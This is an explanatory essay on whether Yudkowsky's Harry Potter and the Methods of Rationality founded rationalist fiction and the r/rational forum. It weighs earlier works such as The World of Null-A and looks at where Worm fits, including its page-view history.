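# Did Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality Found Rationalist Fiction and r/rational?

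## What is rational fiction, and who says Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality started it?

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) as fan fiction, a story that borrows another author's characters and world. He published its 122 chapters, totalling over 660,000 words, in instalments on FanFiction.Net between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. Readers often credit it with founding both the genre of rational or rationalist fiction ("ratfic" for short) and r/rational, the Reddit forum for discussing that genre. Some also say that the story and its successors led readers to the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

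In J. K. Rowling's novels, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise magic and mistreat him. In Yudkowsky's version, Aunt Petunia marries a scientist, and the couple bring Harry up on science and science fiction. He arrives at Hogwarts, the school of magic, with "Enlightenment ideals and the experimental spirit". He tests spells, runs experiments with his classmates Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, proposes rules for how magic works, and wonders why wizards never went to space. All 122 chapters cover a single school year.

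Yudkowsky meant the story to teach. In 2009 he had started LessWrong, a community blog on human rationality, as an offshoot of an older blog, Overcoming Bias, according to Sheon Han's *Rat Traps*. On *More Info*, a page of HPMOR's own website, Yudkowsky directs anyone who wants to learn what Harry knows to the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. He also asked readers to recommend the story widely, and joked that Hermione would be sad if they didn't "help spread rationality". In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him why he writes fiction, and he answered that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. He said that a diagram can explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, but that to make someone feel what it is like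 to reason that way, he has to write a character who is doing it. He chose Harry Potter less deliberately, since by his own account he was reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot came to him.

### What makes a story rational

The moderators of r/rational describe rationality as a quality that any work of fiction can have, whatever its genre or setting. A work is more rational the more it explores thoughtful people honestly pursuing their goals, and the consequences. In a highly rational story, the characters may solve problems by using their knowledge and resources creatively. The author makes the reasons for their decisions clear, the climax depends on an intelligent solution, and the world follows known, consistent rules. The moderators add that no single feature is required and that the overall impression matters more.

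An earlier, stricter version of the same description included a rule that nothing may happen solely because "the plot requires it". In an ordinary adventure, readers would accept a commander leaving the castle gate unguarded on the one night the heroes need to get in. In a rational one, the author has to give a reason, such as a bribe or a fever in the barracks, that fits what the reader already knows about the commander. The old rules also required factions to fight over beliefs and values, not simply because the author had declared one side good and the other evil.

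Fanlore's *Rational Fic*, an entry in a fan-written wiki about fan culture, repeats the subreddit's list and adds how the approach changes fan fiction. Writers "aggressively" repair anything they see as an idiot plot, which is a plot that works only because everyone in it behaves foolishly. They usually make the heroes cleverer than in the source work, sometimes beyond recognition, and the villains cleverer too. Under what Yudkowsky calls the First Law of Fanfiction, a writer who strengthens the protagonists must make their challenges worse to match, so Frodo can't become a Jedi unless Sauron gets the Death Star.

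Sources agree less on whether the reader must be able to solve the story's problems. The earlier r/rational rules required this only of rationalist fiction, the narrower category. The current description lists fair-play mysteries among "adjacent tropes", which the community enjoys but which don't make a story more rational. The list also includes "munchkinry", or exploiting a world's rules in unintended ways. LessWrong's fiction page, by contrast, makes solvability central to its definition. It says that the characters solve problems by thinking, and that the reader could have found the answer first. Yudkowsky evidently held himself to that standard. In his preface to HPMOR, which Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reproduces, he calls it "a rationalist story" whose mysteries are "solvable, and meant to be solved".

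Critics object that these traits are too broad to define a genre. In discussions that Fanlore collects, they argue that the list reduces to plausibility and consistency, which good storytelling needs anyway. The objection has force against the broad label, but much less against the narrow one. Fans have applied the broad label to Andy Weir's *The Martian* and Ted Chiang's "Exhalation", and if those count, a great deal of careful science fiction probably does too.

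### Rational and rationalist

Rationalist fiction is rational fiction that also shows characters using or learning reasoning techniques that a reader could apply. The moderators of r/rational provide separate tags for the two kinds of story. Yudkowsky sets out his version, the Rule of Rationalist Fiction, on *More Info*. The hero should excel by thinking in patterns that readers can, in principle, adopt. A born genius who produces gadgets by some opaque process doesn't qualify, and neither does a schemer whose intricate plans would fail miserably if the reader tried anything similar.

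The Japanese manga *Death Note* has a scene that falls between the two definitions. A student, Light Yagami, owns a notebook that kills people when he writes their names in it, and he uses it on criminals. A detective called L is hunting him. A man appears on television, says that he is L and denounces the killer. Stung, Light writes down the man's name, killing him. The real L then reveals that the dead man was a prisoner due for execution that day, and that the broadcast went out in only one region of Japan. L concludes that the killer must be in that region, which holds roughly a third of the country's population.

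This is rational fiction by almost any reading of the list. The notebook obeys its rules, Light acts out of pride that the story has already established, and L gains ground by making intelligent use of what he has. But the audience sees none of L's reasoning until he announces the result. Sherlock Holmes usually operates this way too, and the LessWrong page rules it out. A determined reader could still learn to arrange a test whose outcome separates the possibilities, though the author has done little to help. Members of r/rational keep arguing about *Death Note* as a whole. One answered that the story is rational but that Light, though clever, is not a rationalist.

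The scene on the train to Hogwarts in HPMOR does meet the narrower definition. Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he has in mind. She can propose other sets of three numbers, and he will say whether each one fits, until she is ready to guess the rule. She proposes sets that fit her first idea, hears yes, and guesses wrong. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Harry explains that she looked only for confirmation and never tried a set she expected to fail. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle in 1960, and a reader who makes the same mistake as Hermione can use the correction in their own life.

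### The claim, from strongest to weakest

People who credit HPMOR with starting the genre differ in how much they claim. The strongest claim comes from a commenter in *Recommendations for EA themed sci fi and fantasy*, a thread on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When another user asked why rationalists write so much fan fiction, the commenter replied that the reason was probably historical, because HPMOR was "the first real piece of 'rational fiction'" and many authors followed in that vein. The word "real" leaves room for earlier stories that the commenter wouldn't count. The commenter makes the claim in passing and doesn't argue for it.

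Fanlore's editors are a little more guarded, writing that HPMOR "is considered to be the first of the kind". They don't say who considers it so, and the sentence has no footnote, though the page has twenty-four. It's also unclear which kind they mean. They first define rational fiction as stories whose characters put rationalist beliefs and techniques into practice, which is close to the narrow definition, and only later give the subreddit's broad one. Their short history of the genre begins before HPMOR, with Yudkowsky's *Rationalist Fiction* (2009), a LessWrong post that discusses older novels under that name. If the genre began with that post, it dates to about 2009 and originated in the LessWrong community, and HPMOR was its first big success.

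Even LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, gives him only qualified credit. According to its fiction page, he "helped kickstart the genre of rationalist fiction". "Helped" implies that others were involved, "kickstart" could mean setting going something that already existed, and the genre in question is the narrow one. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist fiction* says only that he "popularised" it and lists novels that influenced him, so the wiki's editors can hardly have thought that he began from nothing.

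Two of the genre's better-known authors, Daystar Eld and Alexander Wales, devoted the opening episode of their podcast Rationally Writing (2016) to its history. The episode summary traces the genre's roots to the LessWrong community and names two flagships, HPMOR and *Luminosity*, a retelling of the vampire romance *Twilight* by the pseudonymous writer Alicorn. Calling them flagships suggests that they are leading works but doesn't establish that either came first. Fanlore's entry on HPMOR makes a similar claim about influence, saying the story "inspired something of a trend" in rational fan fiction.

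### Four meanings of "founded"

These people only partly disagree, because "founded" can mean at least four things: that HPMOR invented a kind of story, named it, made it popular, or gathered its readers into a community. Such claims can be compatible, just as Edgar Allan Poe usually gets the credit for inventing the detective story and Arthur Conan Doyle for making it popular.

The claim that HPMOR invented the genre is the easiest of these to refute, because one clear earlier example would disprove it. Whether a book counts as an example depends on the definition. The broad definition includes any older book with consistent rules, sensible characters and a clever ending. The narrow one requires a technique on the page that readers can learn, which far fewer books will have. A softer claim, that HPMOR was the first to combine familiar elements in a particular way, is harder to test, since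 almost any book is the first of something if the list of elements is long enough. Han, writing about rationalist blogs, describes the usual life of a genre as starting with "invention by a few early practitioners". If that is the normal pattern, searching for one inventor may be a mistake.

Establishing where the genre's name came from would require finding the earliest text that uses "rationalist fiction" or "rational fiction" in the present sense, and some sign that later writers took the term from it. Yudkowsky used the narrower term, "rationalist fiction", in a blog post on 19 March 2009, eleven months before he published the first chapter of HPMOR, so the novel did not introduce that term. The broader term, "rational fiction", needs a separate search because the same person did not necessarily coin both.

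HPMOR had nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.Net by early 2017, which shows that the novel was popular but not that it made the genre popular. Better evidence would be later authors saying they wrote because of HPMOR, or readers saying it led them to other books of the kind. Fanlore's editors list about ten works in the trend, but concede that HPMOR is an acknowledged influence on only some of them. The rest simply came out during or after its run, which is weak evidence that it influenced them.

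The claim that HPMOR founded r/rational needs different evidence: records of who set up the subreddit, what its first members discussed, and where they had come from. HPMOR certainly brought people together. When it ended, readers planned more than twenty parties across four continents. They also had a subreddit devoted to HPMOR alone, so fans already had somewhere to discuss the story. Crediting HPMOR with r/rational would require showing that its readers went on to join r/rational and shaped what people read there.

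## Did rationalist fiction exist before HPMOR?

Rationalist fiction existed before HPMOR, by Yudkowsky's account. In his 2009 post *Rationalist Fiction*, he asked LessWrong's readers where to find some. A user called MBlume had recently asked which childhood stories might have influenced people towards rationality, and Yudkowsky widened the question to novels of every kind. He set out a strict test, named two novels that passed it, and said he couldn't think of a third in science fiction or fantasy.

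The phrase "rationalist fiction" was probably in use among Yudkowsky's readers some months before he made it the title of that post. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawrence Watt-Evans's Fiction*, praised a fantasy novelist for his realism and complained that even science fiction rarely gets the rationalist character right. A reader, Mike Blume, replied "You mentioned rationalist fiction" and recommended *Fleep*, a comic about a man who wakes up in a phone booth encased in concrete and works out where he is by experiment and calculation.

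### Yudkowsky's three-part test

Under the 2009 test, the hero's skill has to come from a system of techniques that other people in the story's world also study, so a born genius doesn't count. The author has to tell the reader at least some of the principles. The reader also has to follow the hero's thoughts while the hero applies them, instead of hearing a triumphant explanation afterwards.

The first novel to pass is A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, which ran as a magazine serial in 1945. Its hero, Gilbert Gosseyn, lives in a society that trains people in general semantics, a real discipline that the Polish-American scholar Alfred Korzybski set out in the 1930s. Korzybski thought people go wrong by reacting to words as if the words were the things themselves. He blamed habits of thought he traced to Aristotle, and "Null-A" is short for "non-Aristotelian".

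Van Vogt took at least two usable ideas from Korzybski. One is that the map is not the territory, meaning that a belief about the world can be outdated or incomplete, and holding it doesn't change the world. The other is the habit of numbering things that share a name, so that rose1 is not rose2. Someone who distrusts a second lawyer because the first one cheated them is failing to make this distinction. In his post, Yudkowsky singles out the moments when Gosseyn consciously separates different things with the same name, because the reader sees him do it and could do it too. In the novel, general semantics also turns people into superheroes, which Yudkowsky preferred not to discuss.

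His other example is Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling* (1988), in which a group called the Zetetics get their abilities from organised training. Stiegler states principles that readers could try for themselves and shows the Zetetics using them. Yudkowsky thought such books were so rare because an author has to know an interesting technique of reasoning to show a character using one. Van Vogt drew on Korzybski, and Stiegler on the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson, among others.

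Yudkowsky then relaxed the test to require only its last part, the experience of reasoning alongside a character. The works that met it included Greg Egan's *Distress*, some of Watt-Evans's novels, and the episodes of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* about Salvor Hardin, a mayor who keeps his weak planet independent by playing stronger neighbours against each other. A reader can enjoy following Hardin's calculations without learning a method from them.

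Watt-Evans's *The Unwilling Warlord* shows the difference. In the comments on the 2008 post, one reader, denis_bider, complained that the author withheld the cause of a sorcerer's downfall and then revealed something obvious. Another, tardigrade, replied that about nine paragraphs in the middle of chapter 15, less than halfway through the book, give the cause away. If tardigrade is right, Watt-Evans gave readers a fair chance to work out what happened to the sorcerer, but doing so teaches them little about thinking.

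A commenter called billswift objected even to *Null-A*, because Gosseyn was a mutant with two brains. Yudkowsky replied that he "wasn't a mutant rationalist", meaning that Gosseyn's mutation didn't supply his skill at reasoning. The distinction seems fair, and HPMOR depends on it too. Late in that story, readers learn that Voldemort had imprinted his own patterns of thought on the infant Harry, which makes him something of a mutant as well. Harry still passes the test because the techniques he explains come from books anyone can read.

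A user named Tom Talbot doubted that many examples could exist. As far as he knew, Yudkowsky had originated the idea of a rationality technique, comparable to a technique in a martial art. Yudkowsky replied that two authors had written such fiction before him. He wrote this a year before HPMOR, so it is hard to maintain that HPMOR invented the narrow kind of story.

### Sherlock Holmes and the fair-play mystery

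Holmes fails the test badly. In Yudkowsky's view, he has no reproducible method: he "magically" finds the right clues, his long chains of deduction always turn out correct, and anyone who imitated him in real life would be wrong a lot. Holmes is right because Conan Doyle decided he would be. Caledonian, a commenter on the 2008 post, compared Holmes's logic to a theatrical backdrop painted to look like real scenery.

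Several readers defended the Holmes stories. Sideways argued that in a typical story, Holmes first dazzles a client with a deduction and explains it, which gives the reader a template for reasoning from small details. Holmes then solves the main mystery the same way, from details already in the text, and the reader is challenged to solve it before he does. cousin_it cited Wikipedia's claim that the forensic techniques Holmes advocated were in their infancy when Conan Doyle wrote and later became real.

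The defence works better for some stories than for others. TobyBartels thought most of the early ones were impossible to solve and considered them adventure stories. The later ones, written after Agatha Christie had begun publishing, were fairer puzzles. Another commenter, Nebu, remembered being annoyed that Watson described a client's Chinese coins as odd circular jewellery with square holes, since Nebu would have recognised them on sight. Holmes inferred from the coins that the client had recently been to China, but the client could just as well have got them from a friend.

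Holmes's most famous rule is also bad advice: once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be true. In the thread's most popular comment, steven0461 pointed out that what remains is often less probable than a mistake in one of the eliminations. Suppose a detective initially gives a 50% chance that the butler did it and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a trained snake did. The butler then produces an alibi that a guilty man could fake one time in a hundred. Multiplying 50% by one hundredth leaves the butler with a weight of 0.5%, against 0.001% for the snake, so the butler is still 500 times more likely to have done it. Carl Shulman added that an explanation nobody has considered may be more likely than whatever is left on the list.

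Detective fiction did give the genre an important element, though, the solvable plot. By the late 1920s mystery writers had set explicit rules for playing fair with the reader. Ronald Knox's ten commandments of 1929 required the detective to share every clue with the reader at once, and forbade any solution that depended on an accident or an unaccountable intuition. In the same period the early Ellery Queen novels stopped before the ending to challenge readers to name the culprit. Soji Shimada's *The Tokyo Zodiac Murders* (1981) does much the same. Gwern, a commenter on the 2008 post, recommended it because the author gives a major hint and tells you to stop reading before the detective solves the case. Gwern had failed to solve it but didn't blame the author.

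These books come close to the broad definition of rational fiction, and they give the reader a fair chance to find the answer first. They mostly fall short of the narrow definition, because a fair puzzle need not teach anything that works outside it. Nominull made this complaint about Encyclopedia Brown, the boy detective in a long children's series. Brown usually wins by knowing a bit of trivia that contradicts what the culprit said, so a child might conclude that being rational means knowing a lot of facts.

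### Bakker's superhuman monk

R. Scott Bakker's fantasy trilogy *The Prince of Nothing* (2003–2006) provoked disagreement about what the test requires. Its central figure, Anasûrimbor Kellhus, comes from the Dûnyain, a hidden monastic order that has bred and trained its members for intellect over many centuries.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander strongly advocated for the trilogy. In a comment on *Rationalist Fiction*, he granted that Kellhus is one of the mutants, since the order ran a eugenics programme, but argued that the later books describe Kellhus's training and methods in some detail and show him using them from his own point of view. Alexander said he always had a strong sense that he could do the same, "right up until I actually try". He summed up the trilogy as the story of a hero as good at probability theory as Tolkien's Aragorn is at swordfighting.

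After finishing the first volume, cousin_it reported that Kellhus is much better than Aragorn at swordfighting, and that this keeps saving him when he should have thought ahead. According to cousin_it, Kellhus used his mental power mainly to charm people, with very little probability theory. Bindbreaker, who had only started the book, had already seen Kellhus read minds from facial muscles and catch arrows in flight, and wondered what lesson an ordinary person could draw from that. Alexander accepted the complaint but said the series shows its strengths from around the start of the second book, when Kellhus turns to politics, and that this part helped him better understand "superintelligences" and what they might do.

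That answer more or less concedes the point, because a book can help a reader imagine a mind far beyond human without improving the reader's own. Kellhus is a weak example under the narrow definition, and Alexander's remark about what happened when he tried the techniques is about the best argument the critics made against counting Kellhus.

### Is the definition too broad?

Yudkowsky had asked people to say whether each work they recommended was full rationalist fiction or merely conveyed the experience, so the replies are a decent test of the complaint that plausibility and consistency are too little to define a genre. His post drew 193 comments over the years. Michael Vassar's suggestion of *Scooby-Doo* got the most votes. He chose it because its moral is always that the ghost has a natural explanation. Others suggested the Hardy Boys, *Dune*, the *Stargate* television series, Dan Brown's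 thrillers and the picture book *If You Give a Mouse a Cookie*.

No genre contains all of those. The problem also extends beyond adventure stories. Bob Unwin, commenting on the 2008 post, observed that novels outside science fiction and fantasy are full of thoughtful people who achieve their goals through prudent decisions and diligence. He thought they were, in an important sense, more rational than statisticians who know all about Bayesian inference but can't organise their own lives. If sensible characters in a believable world are enough, many realist novels qualify.

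The broad definition does exclude some things. One commenter, FAWS, rejected *The Salvation War*, a web serial in which modern armies fight the legions of Hell, even though it is pro-science throughout. FAWS said that its characters don't reason especially well and are right because the author is on their side. That distinction is useful, but it separates good writing about intelligence from bad, rather than one genre from others, so the objection succeeds against the broad label. Anyone who uses that label has to accept that such stories are very old.

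The narrow definition has the opposite problem. Johnicholas warned that if you insist on specific techniques, "your kids will not have many books to read". He thought a book could do plenty of good by making intelligence and observation look worthwhile. Yudkowsky said he had liked the Encyclopedia Brown books and that they had probably influenced him.

Still, the narrow category wasn't quite as empty as Yudkowsky supposed. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, suggested Terry Pratchett's *The Wee Free Men* (2003). Its young heroine saves herself with two skills a child could practise: First Sight, which is noticing what is in front of her even when she didn't expect it, and Second Thoughts, which is checking her own thinking for distortions. A later commenter, The Dao of Bayes, proposed David Gerrold's *The War Against the Chtorr*, a series from the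 1980s and 1990s. Its hero takes what amounts to a training course in rationality, and Gerrold includes whole sessions in the text. The commenter had learned from the series that rationality could be taught, and had picked up quite a few techniques for handling biases. On that description, the series passes all three parts of the test and is a stronger candidate than most of the thread's other suggestions.

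### What HPMOR added

Yudkowsky had also been writing his own fiction. The *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* on Gwern's website dates two of his stories to 2009. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a human crew meets one alien species that eats its own children and believes this is right, and another that wants to abolish all suffering, including human suffering. The story had appeared only weeks before the March post, but he didn't list it among his examples. *The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover* is fan fiction that mixes the worlds of Greg Egan and Vernor Vinge, so he had borrowed settings before he used Harry Potter's.

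*The Sword of Good*, from later that year, is closer to HPMOR. A man from our world becomes the prophesied hero of a fantasy kingdom and discovers, almost too late, that he has been relying on labels such as "Lord of Dark" instead of making his own moral judgments. Readers can use its lesson, but it is a short story.

HPMOR is many times longer than any of these, which let Yudkowsky teach dozens of ideas and then show Harry misapplying or forgetting them under pressure. Its teaching was also more explicit. Van Vogt had taught Yudkowsky that the map is not the territory, but so subtly that he didn't notice the influence for years. He learned that the phrase was Korzybski's only while he was writing the 2009 post. In HPMOR, Harry explains the number puzzle on the train outright, and readers can find where to study the rest on the story's website.

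The famous source work also helped make Harry's early scheme for getting rich convincing. When an author invents a magic system and the hero finds a loophole in it, readers can suspect that the author planted it. Harry's scheme avoids this because it relies on an exchange rate that Rowling had set, and that millions of readers had seen without doing the sum. In her world, a gold Galleon is worth seventeen silver Sickles, but Harry knows that outside it gold is worth about fifty times as much as silver. He could therefore buy gold with silver among wizards, sell it for silver among ordinary people, and nearly triple his money on each trip.

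*Null-A* had also been serialized, but publishing online let Yudkowsky set his readers a problem and wait for the answer. In February 2015, near the end of the story, he left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers about sixty hours to find a way out. He warned that the story would otherwise have a shorter and sadder ending, a penalty that Ellery Queen's challenge to the reader had not carried.

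### Whether two novels make a genre

A defender of HPMOR's claim can accept all the predecessors and still argue that a genre needs writers who know they are working in it, as well as similar books. Conan Doyle knew Poe's work, and in the first Holmes novel, Holmes dismisses Poe's detective, Dupin, as "a very inferior fellow". No such link connects Yudkowsky's two examples, which are more than forty years apart and which he traces to different thinkers. Stiegler may have read van Vogt, but nobody in the discussion suggests that he was following him.

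The best evidence against this reply is Robert Heinlein's "Gulf" (1949), a story about training exceptionally intelligent people to think better. Yudkowsky half remembered it in the comments, and billswift supplied the title and said that its techniques came mostly from general semantics, like those of the *Null-A* novels. It appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction*, which had serialised *Null-A* four years earlier, so for a short time two leading science fiction writers were basing stories on the same system of reasoning for the same readers. This looks like the start of a tradition, but both writers could have taken the idea directly from Korzybski. By 2009 so little of any tradition survived that Yudkowsky, who had read "Gulf" and *Null-A*, had to ask strangers whether there were other stories like them.

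The reply is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that HPMOR invented a kind of story with a claim about influence. Yudkowsky meets its condition: he had studied his predecessors, written down what they had in common, and produced a much larger example. But a genre needs more than one author following a model. Other writers had to take HPMOR as their model, as Fanlore says happened with *Luminosity* and *The Metropolitan Man*.

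## How did r/rational and its canon form, and where does Worm fit?

The subreddit r/rational was open by 2014, while HPMOR was still unfinished. Fanlore cites a thread from that year in which members argued over the difference between "rational" and "rationalist" fiction. Neither r/rational's front page nor Fanlore's history of the genre names the subreddit's founder or gives its creation date. Yudkowsky is the obvious guess for founder, and he certainly took part, since the moderators recommend his guide to writing rationalist fiction and Fanlore's footnotes cite him there twice.

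At least some of this conversation took place on LessWrong, where readers in the *November 2013 Media Thread* traded opinions of *Worm*, a superhero serial that had just ended. One found it engaging but depressing, like *Game of Thrones*, and another was rushing through the fights by the end. According to Fanlore, many early proponents of the genre came from LessWrong. LessWrong may therefore have been as important as HPMOR in bringing r/rational its first members, though the two audiences overlapped because HPMOR's website sent people to Yudkowsky's essays.

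The subreddit for HPMOR alone, r/HPMOR, has stayed distinct enough from r/rational that *Rational Fiction*, a small discussion group outside Reddit, lists both as inspirations. One copy of r/rational's front page, from years after HPMOR ended, covers about two and a half weeks and has no posts about HPMOR. This is limited evidence, since r/HPMOR is the natural place for such posts. Members asked when *A Practical Guide to Sorcery* would finish, and noted that most of *Worth the Candle* had disappeared from the free web because its author was moving it to Kindle. They had regular threads for recommendations on Mondays, general chat on Fridays and abusing fictional superpowers on Saturdays. The forum had 25,965 subscribers by then. A writer advertising a new serial there had learned only minutes earlier that the genre existed, so people were clearly finding r/rational without coming through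 HPMOR.

On LessWrong in 2015, Ray Alez announced another site for the genre, an archive called *rationalfiction.io* that he hoped would become "the perfect place to publish, discover, and discuss rational fiction". It had gone offline by 2020. LessWrong's fiction page now directs readers who want more to r/rational.

### Which stories followed HPMOR?

Alicorn's *Luminosity* has the closest personal tie to HPMOR. Alicorn wrote for LessWrong and named the story after essays on introspection she had posted there. Her version of Bella, the heroine of *Twilight*, habitually asks herself what she wants, what she has, and how to use the second to get the first, a technique any reader could copy. Alicorn also drew fan art for HPMOR when Yudkowsky was around chapter 22 and asked to appear in the story as a unicorn. He finally added the unicorn at the end of 2013, according to HPMOR's *Author's Note,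 Ch. 99-101*. Fanlore describes *Luminosity* as a response to HPMOR, which is easy to believe given the friendship.

The evidence that HPMOR influenced *Rationalising Death*, a rewrite of *Death Note*, is Yudkowsky's reaction to it. In November 2013 he described it as *Death Note* with, more or less, his Harry in the role of Light Yagami. He found it creepy to read a villain who was at some points "literally quoting my own thoughts", and said he knew this was due to HPMOR's influence. He didn't write the story, so this evidence is second-hand, but if the villain does quote him, there are few other explanations.

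Fanlore's editors also call Alexander Wales's *The Metropolitan Man* (2014) a response. It retells Superman from the point of view of Lex Luthor, who has to decide what to do about a nearly omnipotent alien living on Earth. Wales's podcast names HPMOR as one of the genre's flagships, so he clearly thought it important, but that doesn't explain why he wrote this story.

The evidence of HPMOR's influence is much weaker for two other favourites. Domagoj Kurmaić's *Mother of Learning* (2011–2020) follows a student of magic who repeatedly relives the same month. In *Ra*, by Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, scientists discover magic in the 1970s and engineers treat it as a branch of physics. A wiki article on rationalist fiction lists both under the genre's expansion "following HPMOR", but quotes neither author. It also dates *Ra* to 2010–2015, the years HPMOR ran, although Hughes serialised it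 in 2013 and 2014. Time loops were already familiar from films such as *Groundhog Day*, and Hughes was publishing science fiction online before HPMOR began. Going by the dates, either writer could have read Yudkowsky and borrowed from him, but the dates don't show that either did.

Readers have also added books that HPMOR can't have influenced. *My ratings and reviews of rationalist fiction*, a devoted reader's post on the effective altruism forum, includes both works written explicitly within the genre and "other works that still seem to belong". *Worm* comes first among the long stories, followed by *Worth the Candle* and HPMOR. *The Steerswoman*, a series that Rosemary Kirstein began in 1989, is fifth. Members of r/rational also regularly discuss whether some well-known work belongs in the genre.

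The genre's apparent size depends heavily on these adoptions. The blog post *On rationalist fiction* (2015) described HPMOR as most of the genre by word count and *My Little Pony* fan fiction as most of it by number of titles. But *Worm*, which had ended almost two years earlier, is about two and a half times as long as HPMOR, so the word-count claim can only be true if *Worm* doesn't count as part of the genre.

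### Is Worm rational fiction?

The Canadian writer John C. McCrae, known online as Wildbow, published *Worm* on his own website between June 2011 and November 2013. It is nearly 1.7 million words long. The protagonist, Taylor Hebert, is a bullied fifteen-year-old who can control insects and spiders and wants to be a hero. She joins a gang of teenage supervillains, intending to betray them, but ends up on their side.

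Worm fits the broad definition well. Powers have known limits, and characters with unimpressive powers win by using them cleverly. In one episode, heroes come to arrest Taylor at a school she is visiting and reveal her identity in front of everyone. They have planned the operation with help from a girl who can foresee the future, but Taylor turns her own reputation and the heroes' falling popularity against them and persuades almost a hundred students to help her escape.

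Very little in that scene would improve a reader's thinking, so under the narrow definition *Worm* looks more like *Death Note* than HPMOR. Yudkowsky's wording suggests that he saw the difference. In his November 2013 note he called *Rationalising Death* a "rationalist rewrite", but he didn't call *Worm* rationalist. He praised its characters for using their powers intelligently and its supposed geniuses for not behaving like idiots. He also liked that the "flying bricks", heroes who are simply strong and can fly, came second to people whose powers gave them information or let them calculate odds.

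The two authors also planned their stories differently. Yudkowsky promised readers mysteries they could solve and told them he had planned everything in advance. Wildbow explained his method in the comments on *Worm, a superb story about supers*, a November 2013 blog review. He started each arc with a general sense of its beginning and end, then let the characters act as they wanted. He has said elsewhere that he often wrote himself into corners, and that Taylor's desperate gambits echoed his own desperation to keep the story going. This may be why her escapes feel tense, but readers couldn't be expected to work out a solution that Wildbow hadn't found yet.

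Not everyone accepted that the world was consistent, either. Another commenter on that review had tried *Worm* on Yudkowsky's recommendation and given up early. The commenter asked why, if superpowers were common, every government hadn't worked out how to produce them, and why so many people with powers would choose careers that guaranteed regular fights with human weapons. Wildbow replied that the story deals with both points later. He added that most of the heroes and villains didn't carry guns because doing so would show everyone that they were prepared to kill. He had held such explanations back for the sake of pace, and accepted that some readers would make up their minds before reaching them. That is a fair answer, though readers need a lot of patience to reach the explanations in a book this long.

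### How much did Yudkowsky's recommendation matter?

People sometimes credit HPMOR with making *Worm*'s success possible. The figures come from *The fan-networked capital of self-published web serials* (Pâquet, 2019), published in the writing journal *TEXT*. McCrae gave Pâquet his site's statistics in 2018.

| Month | Page views | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 13 | Wildbow posts the first chapters |
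| July 2011 | 1,773 | First full month |
| June 2012 | 26,844 | One year in |
| June 2013 | 207,833 | More than three months before Yudkowsky's first note on *Worm* |
| November 2013 | 1,390,648 | Yudkowsky recommends *Worm* and the story ends |
| June 2018 | 693,675 | Nearly five years after the ending |

Worm's views grew almost eightfold between June 2012 and June 2013, before Yudkowsky mentioned the story in his notes. An admiring review by the writer Gavin Scott Williams had brought it attention in March 2012, and readers were recommending it to one another. Pâquet attributes the growth to this sort of word of mouth, helped by a reliable schedule of two chapters a week and a comment section under every chapter.

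In his first note, at the start of October 2013, Yudkowsky said only that he was beginning *Worm* and that it looked promising. He first recommended it on 1 November, to readers suffering from "HPMOR withdrawal". The peak month was over by the time of his December note, in which he wrote that he knew of no epic "written faster and better".

In July 2015 Wildbow told Adam Sherman, another web serial author, that his readership doubled when Yudkowsky recommended *Worm*. Wildbow could see his own traffic, so his estimate deserves some weight. If views had kept growing at the previous year's average of about 19% a month, they would have reached roughly 490,000 by November 2013. The actual figure was almost three times that, so a doubling is at least plausible.

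The ending may also have drawn readers to *Worm*. In a review on 13 November, Stafford (2013), who had just spent part of a quiet week catching up, wrote that the main story had ended a couple of weeks earlier, with a handful of epilogues still to come. The climax and the recommendation therefore came within days of each other, and both gave people a reason to read *Worm* that month. Pâquet's published figures skip from June to November, so they can't be used to separate the two effects, and even daily figures might not be enough.

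Page views are also a poor measure of how many people were reading. *Worm* has about 300 chapters. Someone following it twice a week would add around nine views a month, while a newcomer who read all of it in a month would add 300. A thousand such newcomers could add 300,000 views, more than the site's total for June. The November peak may therefore reflect a modest number of new readers reading very quickly.

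Some of *Worm*'s readers certainly came from HPMOR. Henry, the blogger who wrote *Worm, a superb story about supers*, went to HPMOR's website hoping for a new chapter, found the 1 November note instead, and spent the next hour and a half reading *Worm*. In *Thoughts on Writing Serials*, Wildbow (2017) writes that readership only looks steady from a distance, and that it grows when one fan posts a link or "one guy" makes a recommendation that brings thousands. He rejects the idea that his success was luck, because a serial has to be good and appear on time before anyone will recommend it. Both points seem right for *Worm*, since Yudkowsky sent readers to a story that was already growing quickly.

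### A fandom of its own

*Worm*'s fans built most of their community without r/rational. They recorded a complete audiobook, wrote large amounts of fan fiction, and started a podcast that covered the story arc by arc. Pâquet reports that in October 2018 Wildbow had 1,244 patrons paying him a total of US$5,128 a month. He followed *Worm* with other serials and a sequel, *Ward* (2017–2020). In October 2026 he announced that IDW Publishing would adapt *Worm* as a comic, with the first issue due on 1 May 2027.

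Rationalists did take to *Worm*. In a March 2025 report on the Zizians, a group linked to several killings, the *Guardian* described the story as a common reference point among rationalists and noted that the group's founder had taken the name Ziz from one of its monsters. But many *Worm* fans dislike rational fiction. Two of the criticisms of the genre that Fanlore's editors collect come from a subreddit for *Worm* fan fiction. One is the familiar objection that the definition is too broad, and the other is that these stories are often power fantasies about very competent people.

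### Is the community condescending?

Other critics object to the people more than the stories. In discussions cited on Fanlore, they accuse r/rational's members of pseudo-intellectualism and of calling characters and real people stupid or "irrational" for holding different beliefs. The genre invites some of this criticism, because a writer who "fixes" a beloved book by making its hero cleverer implies that the original hero was not very bright. Fans of the original are unlikely to enjoy that.

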